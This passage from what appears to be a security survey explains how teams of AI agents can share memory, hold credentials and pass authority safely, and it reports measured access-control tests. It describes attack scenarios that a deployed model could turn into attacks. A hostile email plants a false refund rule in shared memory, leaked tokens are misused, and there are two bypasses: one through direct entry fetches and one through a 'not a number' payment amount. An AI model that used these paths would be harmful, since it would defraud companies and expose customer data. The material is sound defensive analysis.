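Agent b may receive an entry only if its identity entitles it to read entries with that scope. A service that never returned anything would satisfy this rule, so the researchers also counted the entries that an agent should have received but didn't.

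Retrieval has five steps:

1. The service searches for entries whose meaning is close to the query.
2. It removes the entries that the agent isn't entitled to read.
3. It resolves conflicts over time, so that a current entry replaces an outdated one.
4. It attaches the provenance of each remaining entry.
5. It ranks the entries and delivers them.

An ordinary memory search selects notes only by their similarity to the query. If the web research agent searched for late parcels, it might receive a customer's home address because the note containing it matched the query.

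The scope field sets who may read an entry, and MemClaw limits writing separately through trust levels. An agent at level 0 can only read. Level 1 adds writing within the agent's own fleet, level 2 adds reading from other fleets, and level 3 adds writing to them. These levels would keep a compromised inbox agent from writing to another fleet's memory, but they wouldn't protect the payments agent, which belongs to the same fleet.

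### The live test

Margalit and colleagues tested the running service on 30 May 2026, using a single new tenant. To test provenance, they wrote 50 chains of four entries, in which each entry after the first named the previous one as its source. They then traced each chain back from its last entry and recovered all 50 in full, with the correct writer at every step. The median step took 0.29 seconds.

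The test shows that MemClaw preserves the provenance it receives. But the test program supplied the link to each earlier entry itself, so the result doesn't show what happens if a compromised agent leaves out a source. The writer's name is harder to fake because, when an agent logs in with its own key, MemClaw takes its identity from the key and discards any other name the agent sends.

In a test of memory sharing, one agent wrote 40 facts for its own fleet. Agents in that fleet found them in 117 of 120 attempts, and agents in other fleets found none in 80 attempts. With only 80 attempts, the true leakage rate could still be as high as about 4.6%.

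Another test was less reassuring. It used four fleets of six agents, and one agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. Of these 192 searches, 164 should have found nothing, but 72 of those (44%) returned the secret. The searches used a key that covers the whole tenant, so they tested the service's fleet filter more than any agent's own permissions. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the zero in the sharing test, and a company would be wise to plan around the 44% figure until someone explains the difference.

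The most instructive failure occurred when agents fetched entries directly by identifier instead of searching. An agent at trust level 1 could read another fleet's entry this way, which its level should have prevented. The service correctly identified the agent, but the code that handled these requests checked only whether the agent belonged to the right tenant, and ignored its fleet, its trust level and the entry's scope. Anyone in the tenant who learned an entry's identifier could therefore read the entry. The developers fixed this the next day. In new tests, agents at level 1 failed to fetch another fleet's entry in all 36 attempts, while agents at level 2, which are allowed to do so, succeeded in all 36.

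The researchers tested the service's handling of contradictions for accuracy, but it also matters for security. When the service accepted two contradictory entries, the newer one replaced the older one in all 90 cases. That helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but it could equally help a compromised agent replace a true entry with a false one. The service can also reject corrections. It rejected 206 of 400 writes as duplicates, and a correction is easily mistaken for a duplicate because it often differs from the original by a single word. If the inbox agent has stored a false refund limit, the service may reject the right limit as a repeat of the wrong one.

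These tests covered one tenant, and none involved a hostile writer. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that an independent test would be stronger evidence than their own.

### Every route to an entry

The failed check on direct fetches shows that a memory service has to enforce a read rule on every route to an entry. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation applied to memory. Developers may check the search function carefully because they think of search as the way agents reach entries, and leave other functions with an older or weaker check.

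Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, the documentation for a memory product, warns that some of the product's functions accept a user's identifier but don't use it to restrict access. Storing an identifier with an entry doesn't ensure that every later read checks it, and one search function accepts a session number but doesn't filter results by it. The documentation advises against having the application filter a short list of results afterwards, because this can miss relevant entries and doesn't create a real access boundary.

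A fairly simple test can show whether shared memory enforces limits on what each agent can read. The company stores a harmless marker that a certain agent has no right to read, then has that agent try to retrieve it through every function the memory offers, including search, direct fetches, exports and links from other entries. The agent should use its own credential, because a key that covers the whole tenant will retrieve the marker whether or not the narrower limits work.

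### Restrictions on summaries

Agents constantly turn entries into other entries, and a summary of a secret may be as sensitive as the secret. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, deal with this by tying each entry's read limit to its provenance. Their system has a private memory for each user and a shared memory. Each entry permanently records when it was created, which user and agents contributed to it, and which resources they used. When agent a works for user u at time t, it may read the entries in

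M(u, a, t) = {m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)}.

Here A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to entry m, and A(u, t) is the set of agents that the user may currently use. R(m) is the set of resources behind the entry, and R(a, t) is the set that the reading agent may currently open. An agent can therefore read an entry only if it has access to everything that went into the entry. Because the rule uses current permissions, an agent that loses access to a database also loses access to the notes derived from it.

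The rule may be too strict for a team with a clear division of labour. In the imaginary company, the payments agent cannot open the mailbox or the customer database, so under the rule it could not read the inbox agent's summaries or the records agent's findings. This would block the false refund note, but it would also block every genuine refund. Companies often divide work so that one agent can use another's conclusion without seeing the data behind it.

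*Collaborative Memory* also has write policies, which can remove names or other sensitive details before the system stores an entry. Like read limits, these policies mainly protect secrets. In the experiments, a language model applied them, and Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a model may sometimes breach them.

MAP-Graph uses a simpler rule for summaries. When an agent derives an entry from several others, only the agents that could read all of them may read the new one. If the supervisor and the records agent can read one source, and the supervisor and the payments agent can read another, only the supervisor can read a summary of both. If the sources have no reader in common, only the agent that wrote the summary can read it. In the version that limited reads by each entry's own label, derived entries did not inherit their sources' limits, which probably explains why 43% of unauthorised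 reads succeeded.

By default, MAP-Graph also lets every agent in the task read an entry that has no source with a recorded scope. A safer default would restrict the entry to its writer until somebody decides otherwise.

### Whether an entry may support an action

An agent may be allowed to read a customer's email without being allowed to issue a refund based on it. Wang and colleagues describe this as the difference between retrieval and authorisation. A search finds entries relevant to a query, but whether an entry may support an action depends on the entry's history and on what the action could do.

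MAP-Graph first removes the entries that the agent may not read. It then gives each remaining entry a score,

score = s × ρ,

where s measures how well the entry matches the query and ρ, called path trust, measures how far the system trusts the entry's ancestry. Path trust is a product of several factors, including the reliability of the original source, a penalty for each rewording and the reliability of the agent that wrote the entry. An untrusted or poisoned ancestor multiplies it by 0.25.

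For example, suppose an agent writes a message based on a source with a trust of 0.8. The penalty for an agent's message is 0.08, and a writer's default reliability is 0.95. Leaving aside a small bonus for verified sources, the path trust is 0.8 × (1 − 0.08) × 0.95, or about 0.70. If the ancestry also includes an untrusted source, the path trust falls to 0.17 at most.

When an agent proposes an action, the system compares the path trust of the supporting entries with a threshold of 0.30 for answering a question, 0.60 for an ordinary action or 0.85 for a high-risk one. An entry with a path trust of 0.70 could therefore support a calendar change but not a large payment. Another rule blocks any high-risk action that relies on an entry with an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor, whatever the entry's path trust.

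MAP-Graph depends on labels that mark which sources are untrusted. The benchmark supplied these labels to every version, and MAP-Graph's advantage came from tracing them through later entries. A comparison system that had the same labels but checked only the latest entry failed in 36% of the poisoned tasks. A company can't expect anyone to label false information as false, but it can label information by origin, for example by marking everything from outside email as untrusted.

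Wang and colleagues' results also have limits. MAP-Graph chose the exact right response in only 73% of tasks. The 95% success rate also counts safe but incorrect interventions, such as blocking an action when it should only have removed a private detail. In the tasks that tested judgements of risk, it allowed 9% of actions that it should have stopped. Wang and colleagues also wiped the memory after every task, so they didn't test how the system copes with poison that builds up over weeks.

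### Private by default

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every entry should start out private. An agent could share an entry only with a list of named readers, in a workspace for a particular task, or through an export that a human approves. The system would never share highly sensitive entries automatically. Agents could reach stored memory only through a single component that enforces these rules. This would prevent the kind of gap that MemClaw had, as long as nobody left another route open.

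AgentKernel labels each entry separately for secrecy and trustworthiness. Labels that cover a whole session are often too restrictive. Suppose an agent handles a user's preference, a private email and a web page in one session. A single label would mark all three as both secret and untrusted, so the agent could hardly use any of them. With separate labels, the preference stays usable. However, the system has to work out which sources each entry came from, and Zou and colleagues concede that an attacker could write text that makes those sources harder to identify.

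The design also marks retrieved memory as data, not instructions. This probably helps less than it seems to, because in the OpenClaw worm experiments, telling agents the same about outside content made little difference overall. Zou and colleagues report no measurements of how well their memory design works, so its main contribution is the default that agents share notes only deliberately. If the inbox agent has to choose to share a note, the company at least has a point at which to check it.

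### How much bad memory is too much?

*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tests, without an attacker, a version of the idea that a few bad memory entries do no harm among many good ones. An agent wrote four candidate answers to each of 20 open-ended questions. An evaluator biased towards long answers picked one answer to each question, and these went into memory. A second agent then worked from that memory, and Liu measured how far its results differed from those it produced with a clean memory.

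The difference was 1.2 at the lowest share of biased entries tested, 20%, and rose steadily to 9.7 at 100%. Liu concludes that there was "no observed safe threshold".

Liu's test of twenty questions on a single model is enough to show that bias can pass through memory, but not to establish the smallest share needed for this to happen. Liu tested no share between zero and 20%, so there could be a threshold at 5% or 10%. The small positive value at 20% could also be partly chance, since the measure is a distance and can't be negative. The paper gives no margin of error for that value.

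Two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also showed no effect, although Liu ran Sonnet only once. A bias towards answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. Having a language model merge and summarise the entries cut the length effect by 84%.

The share of bad entries in shared memory may be a poor measure of the danger from a deliberate attack. A single false refund rule can do its full damage if the payments agent retrieves it at the right moment, whereas a slight preference for long answers has to build up over many entries to do harm. The attacks in *MemoryDojo* needed only one poisoned tool result per sequence.

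### What sharing is worth

Giving each agent its own memory is the safest choice, but it loses the benefits of sharing. The best measurement of those benefits comes from Rezazadeh and colleagues. In their test, five users asked questions about news articles to six specialised agents, each with its own collection of articles. Compared with separate memories, shared memory cut the number of calls to the collections by up to 61% when half of the questions overlapped between users, and by 59% when three quarters did. Accuracy stayed above 90%, slightly better than with separate memories.

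In that experiment, however, every user could use every agent and the whole memory. The researchers also tested a team with unequal permissions on 200 invented business questions. Sharing still reduced the number of calls, but the questions had no agreed answers, so nobody could tell whether quality suffered. The 61% is therefore the benefit of unrestricted sharing, and a company that sets tight scopes should expect less.

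Wang and colleagues report that, on tasks without any poison or forbidden data, agents succeeded 84% of the time without stored memory, 86% with separate memories and 89% with a fully shared one. Simple read limits left the 89% figure almost unchanged, so most of the benefit remained, though it was small in these tasks even without the limits.

Sharing may cause more problems when several people rely on one memory. *GateMem* (2026) tests such systems in 91 long scenarios and finds a consistent tension between being useful, respecting each person's access rights and forgetting what somebody has asked to delete. Sharing makes the most sense when agents repeatedly need the same facts and few of those facts are secret. An agent's drafts and unfinished reasoning rarely fit that description, and keeping them private does little harm.

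### A false refund rule

Suppose an attacker emails the imaginary company and persuades the inbox agent to record a rule in the shared notes that lost-parcel claims under $100 need no order check. The attacker then sends 20 false $90 claims a day for ten days before the company notices. If the payments agent follows the rule, the company loses 20 × $90 × 10, or $18,000. Without shared memory, the first email could have led to at most one false refund.

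| Arrangement | What the inbox agent can store | What the payments agent does | Loss from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scopes | A rule for all claims | Follows it | $18,000 |
| Read scopes only | A rule for all claims | Follows it | $18,000 |
| Read and write scopes with provenance | A note on one claim | Waits for a confirmed order | $0 |

Without scopes, every agent can read the rule and copy it into other notes. The web research agent, which mostly visits websites that strangers control, can also read any customer details in the notes.

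Read scopes solve only this last problem. The company can hide customer details from the web research agent, but the payments agent needs the refund notes to do its job, so the false rule still does just as much damage.

In the third arrangement, the company keeps its rules apart from its notes on individual claims. All the agents can read the rules, but only an employee can change them. The inbox agent can write notes only on the claim it is handling, so the attacker's text stays attached to that claim. The memory software, not the agent, records each note's writer and sources. Before a refund goes out, a program checks that a note from the records agent confirms the order and lists the customer database as its source.

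Provenance matters because the supervisor might read the remark and restate it in a summary. A check based only on the writer's name would then accept the summary because it came from the supervisor. If the summary inherits the sources of everything the supervisor read, the check can still trace it back to an outside email. Inherited provenance also helps the company find copies of the remark if it later has to remove them.

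Every genuine refund also starts with an outside email, so MAP-Graph's rule against high-risk actions with an untrusted ancestor would block them all. The company needs an exception, and one fairly safe option is to let only the order number through, have an ordinary program look it up, and treat the result as coming from the database.

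## What credentials should each agent hold, and how should it pass authority on?

The limits on shared memory work only if the memory service can tell the agents apart. MemClaw identifies an agent by its login key, so it couldn't distinguish the five agents if they all used the same key. Payment systems and databases also rely on credentials to tell agents apart. Each agent should therefore have its own credential, covering little more than its current task. When it gives work to another agent, it should pass on only the authority that the work requires.

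### Four ways to give agents access

The simplest way to give a team of agents access is to have them share one service account. Alternatively, the employee who starts a task can give her own access token to the first agent, and each agent passes it on with the work. This is easy with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets an application act for a user without knowing the user's password. The company could also give each agent a separate identity, or keep all the secrets in a broker, a separate program that makes calls to other systems for the agents.

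These arrangements differ most in what an attacker gains by taking over a single agent. The table shows this for the inbox agent, which is an easy target because it reads strangers' emails.

| Arrangement | What the thief gains | Name in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The mailbox, the customer database and the payment system | The shared account |
| User's own token | Everything the token allows the employee to do | The employee |
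| Separate identity | The mailbox and the shared notes | The inbox agent |
| Broker | The calls the broker permits the inbox agent, until its token expires | The inbox agent, in the broker's records |

The shared account is the worst choice for a team with such an exposed member. It also makes an investigation harder, because accountability breaks down when several agents use one set of credentials (Goswami, 2025, *Agentic JWT*).

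Passing on the employee's token can be just as bad, depending on what she can access. If a finance manager starts the task, the inbox agent may end up with her access. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and their permissions tend to be coarse. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) contrasts access to the whole of Google Drive with what an agent usually needs, such as reading one file until a certain time.

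If the inbox agent has its own identity, the thief gets only that agent's access. But the agent always has that access, even when its current task doesn't require it. If its credential is an ordinary password or key, the thief can also copy it and use it from another computer.

A broker deals with both problems. In Sweeney's design, a call takes six steps:

1. The agent sends its request to the broker, along with a short-lived token and a proof signed with the agent's private key.
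2. The broker checks the token and the proof.
3. It checks that the token covers the requested operation.
4. It takes the real credential from a vault that the agent cannot open.
5. It uses that credential to call the other system.
6. It returns only the response to the agent.

A thief who copies a compromised agent's token and private key could call the broker until the token expires, so Sweeney slightly overstates the protection in concluding that the agent has nothing worth stealing. Sweeney recommends a token lifetime of 15 minutes and allows an hour at most. The thief can also make any permitted call from inside the agent and read the response. The benefit is that the thief never gets the underlying credential, which might work for months and give access to much more.

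Some products already keep the main credentials away from the agent. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine that runs the agent's code gets a narrower token for each session. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's access.

### How skills leak credentials

Agents often leak secrets through ordinary carelessness. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are add-on packages that combine written instructions for the model with code for it to run. Many agent programs run skills directly on the user's machine, where a skill's code can read any key that the agent's process can read.

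The researchers sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, in February 2026. They used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate six times in a sandbox with fake credentials, three times on ordinary work and three times with hostile text in the material it processed. Three reviewers then compared the behavior of each of the 1,427 skills that had acted suspiciously with its description.

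Confirmed leaks appeared in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the separate problems in the careless skills (1,007 of 1,371) and 59% of all 1,708 problems when the malicious skills are included.

Debug logging means printing a program's internal values to check that it works. A developer might print a token while testing a login and forget to delete the line before publishing the skill. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on a screen or in a log file. Agent software also feeds printed text back to the model, so the token enters the agent's context, where someone who can talk to the agent may be able to extract it. One Google Workspace skill printed both its access token and the refresh token for getting new ones. In 237 of the careless skills, the leak appeared only when the researchers added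 hostile text.

Another 107 skills had credentials written into their published files. Deleting the credentials from the original files was not enough, because they remained in more than 50 independent copies, so the owner of a leaked credential also has to cancel it. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted coding, but that means little without the comparable figure for skills that leaked nothing.

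The 3.1% figure is the share of skills on one marketplace, not of installations, so it doesn't show how often agents in actual use leak credentials. It may also be too low, since the keyword search excluded 8,343 skills before closer examination. Still, the results are a good argument for a broker, because a skill cannot print a key that never enters the agent's environment. Separate identities would not remove the careless code that prints a key, but they would reduce what it exposes.

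### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Moving credentials out of the agent makes their new location a target. Drift, an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for the systems its customers connected it to. These included Salesforce, a service in which companies keep records of customers and sales.

Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between about 8 and 18 August 2025. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, a figure the report does not give.

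Salesloft later said, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, that the attacker first accessed its GitHub account, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there. The attacker apparently did not need to manipulate the chat agent's model. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid, and according to Google, the thefts did not come from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

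The stolen data led to further access. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. So even a token restricted to Salesforce could lead to other systems if someone had pasted keys for those systems into a support case. To work out an agent's reach, a company has to check both the agent's permissions and any credentials in the data the agent can read.

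Narrow tokens limited which email accounts the attacker could read. The attacker also stole tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the attacker could not use them to open other accounts at the same companies.

Tokens that require a private key would have been harder to abuse if Salesloft had stored the keys separately. A broker makes each agent a less attractive target but becomes a very attractive one itself because, like Drift, it holds everybody's credentials. A company that uses a broker should guard it more closely than any of its agents, and should not build it around a language model that reads outside text.

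### Token exchange

Once agents have separate identities, they need a way to show whom they are acting for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), better known as RFC 8693, defines a standard for this.

In the imaginary company, say an employee named Maria asks the supervisor to settle a customer's claim, and the supervisor brings in the payments agent. The exchange would go as follows:

1. The supervisor gives the payments agent a token that identifies Maria as the user and the supervisor as the one acting for her.
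2. The payments agent sends this token to the company's authorization server, the program that issues tokens. It adds a second token that identifies itself, and states which system it wants to use and what permissions it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens against the company's policy.
4. The server issues a new token. This names Maria as the user, the payments agent as the current actor and the supervisor as an earlier actor.
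5. The payments agent presents the new token to the payment system.

The payments agent sends its own token along with Maria's so that the payment system can see that the agent is acting for her, which is called delegation. If the agent sent only Maria's token, the payment system would treat the agent as Maria, which is impersonation.

Under section 4.1 of the standard, the payment system must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors "are informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". The payment system can still refuse a refund because the current actor is the inbox agent, but it can't refuse one because the inbox agent appeared earlier in the chain, even though that would be a useful warning in this company.

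The standard also has no general rule that each new token must allow less than the one before. It suggests limiting a token's permissions and lifetime, but leaves the decision to the authorization server. A badly configured server could pass Maria's full authority down the whole chain.

The chain can be wrong even as a record. Sweeney describes a weakness reported to the OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised agent in the middle of a chain could combine tokens from two unrelated delegations, and the server would then sign a record of a delegation that never took place. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and validating the chain. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) uses separate fields for the acting agent and the person or system that started the task. More reliable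 records would help investigators, but they don't by themselves limit what an agent can do.

### Passing on a subset

Attenuation provides that limit by letting an agent pass on only a subset of its own authority. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes tokens that list the tools an agent may call and the values it may use. An agent can derive a narrower token (the child) from its own (the parent) and give the child to another agent.

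In the first version of the proposal, Niyikiza writes C(T) for the set of calls that a token T allows, where each call is a tool together with its input values. The central rule is

C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

Suppose the supervisor has a token that lets it refund any customer. A customer's claim on ticket 4417 is worth $45, so the supervisor derives a token for refunds of up to $50 on that ticket. If a is the amount in dollars and k is the ticket number, then

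C(parent) = {refund(a, k) : any amount a and any ticket k}

C(child) = {refund(a, k) : 0 ≤ a ≤ 50 and k = 4417}.

The new token permits only calls that its parent token also permits, so it is valid. The supervisor signs it and includes the payments agent's public key, so only a holder of the matching private key can use it. The payment system then checks what the payments agent tries to do.

| Attempt | Result | Reason |
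|---|---|---|
| Refund $45 on ticket 4417 | Allowed | Within both limits |
| Refund $80 on ticket 4417 | Refused | Above $50 |
| Refund $45 on ticket 4418 | Refused | Wrong ticket |
| Refund $45 on ticket 4417 to a newly named bank account | Refused | The token doesn't list an account field |
| Give another agent a token for refunds of up to $60 | Refused when that agent uses it | Wider than the parent token |
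| Refund $45 on ticket 4417 ten times | Allowed | The token doesn't limit the number of calls |

The added bank account field is rejected because once a token limits any of a tool's fields, calls to that tool may use only the fields the token lists. Without this strict default, the supervisor would have to anticipate every field an attacker might add.

In the last row, the payments agent could pay out $450 despite a $50 limit because, as Niyikiza acknowledges, the tokens do not control how often an agent makes a permitted call. The payment system could close this gap by refusing a second refund on the same ticket.

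Attenuation also does not prevent the supervisor from delegating when it shouldn't. If a false note convinces the supervisor that an attacker's claim is genuine, it will issue a valid token for the refund. A valid signature does not show that an action is permitted, let alone sensible. The token still limits the mistake to one ticket and $50 per refund, whereas under the original arrangement the payments agent could refund any customer at any time.

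In the example, the supervisor originally had access only to the shared notes, but it now holds a token that can refund anyone. An attacker who takes over the supervisor can therefore directly access the company's money. It would be safer for an ordinary program to check the order and issue a limited token for each ticket, which the supervisor would then pass on.

### Checking the chain

When authority has passed through several agents, something has to check every step. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) describes how the payment system could do this without contacting an authorization server, using the whole chain of tokens and the public key of the first token's issuer.

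The payment system verifies every signature, then checks that each token grants only permissions its parent has and expires no later than its parent. It also checks that the chain is no longer than the first token permits. Each child token contains a hash of its parent, a short fingerprint that changes if the parent changes, so nobody can attach the child to a different parent with broader permissions. Finally, the calling agent must prove that it holds the private key for the last token.

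Niyikiza's tokens work much the same way, and Asor hopes the two designs will converge. Replying to Niyikiza's proposal on a mailing list, a reviewer named Neil objected that creating a narrow token leaves the broader parent valid, and asked what would stop an agent from reusing the parent. Asor's main answer is to bind every token to its holder's key. The payments agent may see the supervisor's token in the chain, but cannot use it without the supervisor's private key. This doesn't help if an attacker compromises the supervisor, which holds both the token and the key.

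Sweeney instead routes every delegation and every call through the broker. When one agent delegates to another, the broker refuses the request unless the requested authority is narrower than the delegating agent's. Because the broker handles every call, it can also count them, so a token can set a limit such as ten calls.

| | Offline checking (Niyikiza, Asor) | Server in the path (Sweeney) |
|---|---|---|
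| Passing on authority | The agent signs a narrower token | The agent asks the server for one |
| Limit on the number of calls | Needs a separate control | Included in the token and enforced by the server |
| Existing services | Need software that can check the chain | Receive ordinary calls from the server |
| Cancelling a token early | Depends on how recently the service updated its list | Takes effect within seconds |
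| If the server is unavailable | Agents can continue with the tokens they have | Agents lose access |
| Most damaging theft | The first issuer's signing key | The credentials in the vault |

Offline checking makes the most sense when agents work across several organisations or have unreliable connections. The imaginary company runs all five agents itself, so it would probably do better with a server, which would let it limit the number of refunds and keep its existing payment system. Asor regards the approaches as complementary. A company could issue its tokens through a server and still have each service check the chain.

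These proposals are Internet-Drafts, not standards. An Internet-Draft is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind OAuth. It can change at any time and lapses after at most six months unless renewed. Sweeney counts several dozen drafts on agent identity or delegation. Niyikiza says that formal verification of the subset rules, on which the whole design depends, is still in progress. A company can already apply the principle of attenuation, but today's token formats may not last.

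### Agentic JWT

Goswami's *Agentic JWT* focuses more on what an agent is and why it is acting. It identifies each agent by a hash of its prompt, tools and configuration. Its tokens link an action to what the user asked for, and optionally to a step in an approved workflow. A small library inside the agent's process recalculates the hash and obtains the tokens. If someone swaps one of the agent's tools, the hash no longer matches the registered one, and the agent cannot get a token.

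The hash would probably miss an ordinary prompt injection, because a hostile email doesn't change the agent's registered prompt or tools. The link to a workflow step might still block the action requested in the email. Goswami reports that a prototype stopped every attack tested and added less than two milliseconds of delay, but leaves the full evaluation to a later paper. The related Internet-Draft expired in July 2026. Sweeney's protocol makes the hash optional and advisory, citing a patent filing on the mechanism.

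### Whose permissions should an agent have?

These designs do not settle whether an agent should have its own identity and permissions or inherit those of its user.

A separate identity lets logs distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. When an agent impersonates Maria, the payment system records its actions as hers, and an investigator may not be able to tell them apart. A separate identity also lets the company cut off the agent without locking Maria out. And some agents have no user whose permissions they could inherit. The inbox agent, for example, starts work when an email arrives from a stranger, who has no permissions in the company's systems.

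*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents and does not define a new protocol. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted it as the basis for a draft of its own. According to API Evangelist's summary, each agent gets exactly one identifier, backed by short-lived credentials, and OAuth handles delegation from users.

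The argument for inheritance is that an agent with broad permissions of its own can do things for people that they aren't allowed to do themselves. For example, a trainee at the company who may view customer records but not edit them could ask the records agent to make a change, and the database would accept it because the agent has permission to edit. This is called the confused deputy problem, and Niyikiza's tokens are meant to avoid it by having the agent act only under authority that arrives with the task. Inheritance also means the company doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions, which matters when there are many agents and they may exist for only a few minutes.

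But a user's permissions usually go far beyond the task, which is why the phishing exercise at Anthropic could expose an employee's cloud credentials.

A sensible compromise is to identify both the user and the agent, and allow an action only if both may take it and the task requires it. If U is the set of actions open to the user, A the set open to the agent and T the set that the task needs, the agent may take the actions in

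U ∩ A ∩ T.

For the trainee's request, U contains only viewing, so the records agent cannot edit anything. If a manager makes the same request, U also contains editing, and the agent can edit the entry the task concerns. Token exchange can supply the names needed to look up U and A, and an attenuated token can express T. When the inbox agent works without a user, only A and T limit it, so the company has to keep that agent's own permissions especially narrow.

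It is also unclear what an agent's identity should refer to. Sweeney recommends a new key for every session, which makes a stolen key less useful but gives the receiving system little information about the agent. The operator can replace the underlying model without invalidating the credential. Bu, commenting on Kasselman and colleagues' draft, suggested distinguishing the part of an agent that plans from the part that uses credentials. An injected instruction that misled the planner would then still have to satisfy the narrower rules on the part that uses credentials.

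Under zero trust, systems verify every request wherever it comes from. Guidance on this approach from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for a strong identity for every person and every program, according to Goswami's summary. That supports giving agents identities but doesn't settle what permissions they should have. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to AI agents, and asked for comments on how an agent should receive authority to act on someone's behalf.

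## What decides whether an agent's action is allowed?

Code outside the model should decide whether to allow each action an agent requests, by checking it against rules the agent cannot change. This policy check differs from a credential, which determines which systems an agent can access. For example, a payments agent needs a credential that lets it issue refunds, but that credential also works when an attacker has persuaded the agent to issue one. A policy check can refuse that refund even though the credential is valid.

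### Why the model shouldn't decide

The easiest way to set rules for an agent is to write them into its instructions, for example by telling the payments agent never to refund more than the price of an order. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, point out that such rules only guide the model, and that text it reads later can override them. They compare the model to a user of an operating system. The system's core checks each request to open a file rather than relying on users to stay within their rights, and the software that runs an agent should check the model's requests the same way.

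The code that checks whether an action is allowed is safer in a separate program from the code that processes outside input. In all four OpenClaw-style programs that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code controlling access to files had the same privileges as the code processing outside input, so an attacker who took over the input code could probably interfere with the file check too.

### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

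*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. A capability gate decides which tools an agent has, while per-call authorisation decides whether the agent may make a particular call with the values it has filled in. The payments agent needs the refund tool, so a capability gate alone lets it refund any amount to anyone. Most software also checks that the amount is a number and the account is a string of text, but an attacker's account number passes that check too.

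Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three had capability gates by default. None had a default check that compared the values in each call with a policy and refused calls that violated it. Developers can add one, but only if they know it is missing. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain changed the merchant's payout account to the attacker's as soon as the model's output contained the request. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks.

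The gap matters more with some models than with others. In a related test of 27 models, hostile text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. The test ran in a sandbox on scenarios written by one researcher, and individual models varied widely. The difference is still relevant because companies tend to use cheap models for high-volume work such as refunds.

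A hypothetical case in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance shows the same problem without payments. An organisation lets an agent write to the whole file system so it can install updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. It needed permission to change files, but nothing checked which files it changed.

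*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) breaks least privilege down further, into five things a company can limit: which tools an agent sees, whether the current step may use a tool, which values the call may contain, how much of the result goes back to the model, and what authority a helper agent receives. A capability gate covers only the first.

### One call, step by step

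Suppose the payments agent requests a refund of $45 on ticket 4417. Mellafe Zuvic's policy check, ScopeGate, tests the tool, the values, the amount and a key that guards against repeats, and refuses the request if any test fails. The sequence below also checks the agent's identity and task.

1. **Who is asking?** The program takes the agent's identity from its credential and confirms that this agent may use the refund tool. The inbox agent would fail here.
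2. **For which task?** It looks up ticket 4417 and confirms that the ticket is open and that the supervisor has assigned it to the payments agent.
3. **On which resource?** It finds the order behind the ticket and confirms that the money would go back to the card that paid for it.
4. **With which arguments?** It confirms that the amount is an ordinary number, above zero and no higher than the price of the order.
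5. **Has this happened before?** It requires a key, issued by trusted software, that is unique to this refund. The payment system can then recognise a repeat and refuse it.
6. **Did everything pass?** It allows the call only if every step succeeded. An error counts as a refusal.

The details of step 4 are easy to get wrong. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment if the amount was greater than the limit. Computers have a special value for "not a number", and any such comparison with it is false, so a payment of that amount got through. The corrected version requires the amount to lie within the permitted range, which this value never does. In small tests by the tool's own developer, the corrected version refused all 48 disguised or malformed requests in a prepared set. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could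 adapt over 40 rounds, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls in another test.

The information the rules rely on must also come from a source the agents can't influence. In the imaginary company, the records agent can edit customer entries. If step 3 took the refund account from those entries, an attacker who controlled the records agent could change the account first, and the refund would then be allowed. The program should instead use the payment system's record of the card. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and excludes any policy data that came from a model, even indirectly.

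### When the reviewing agent fails

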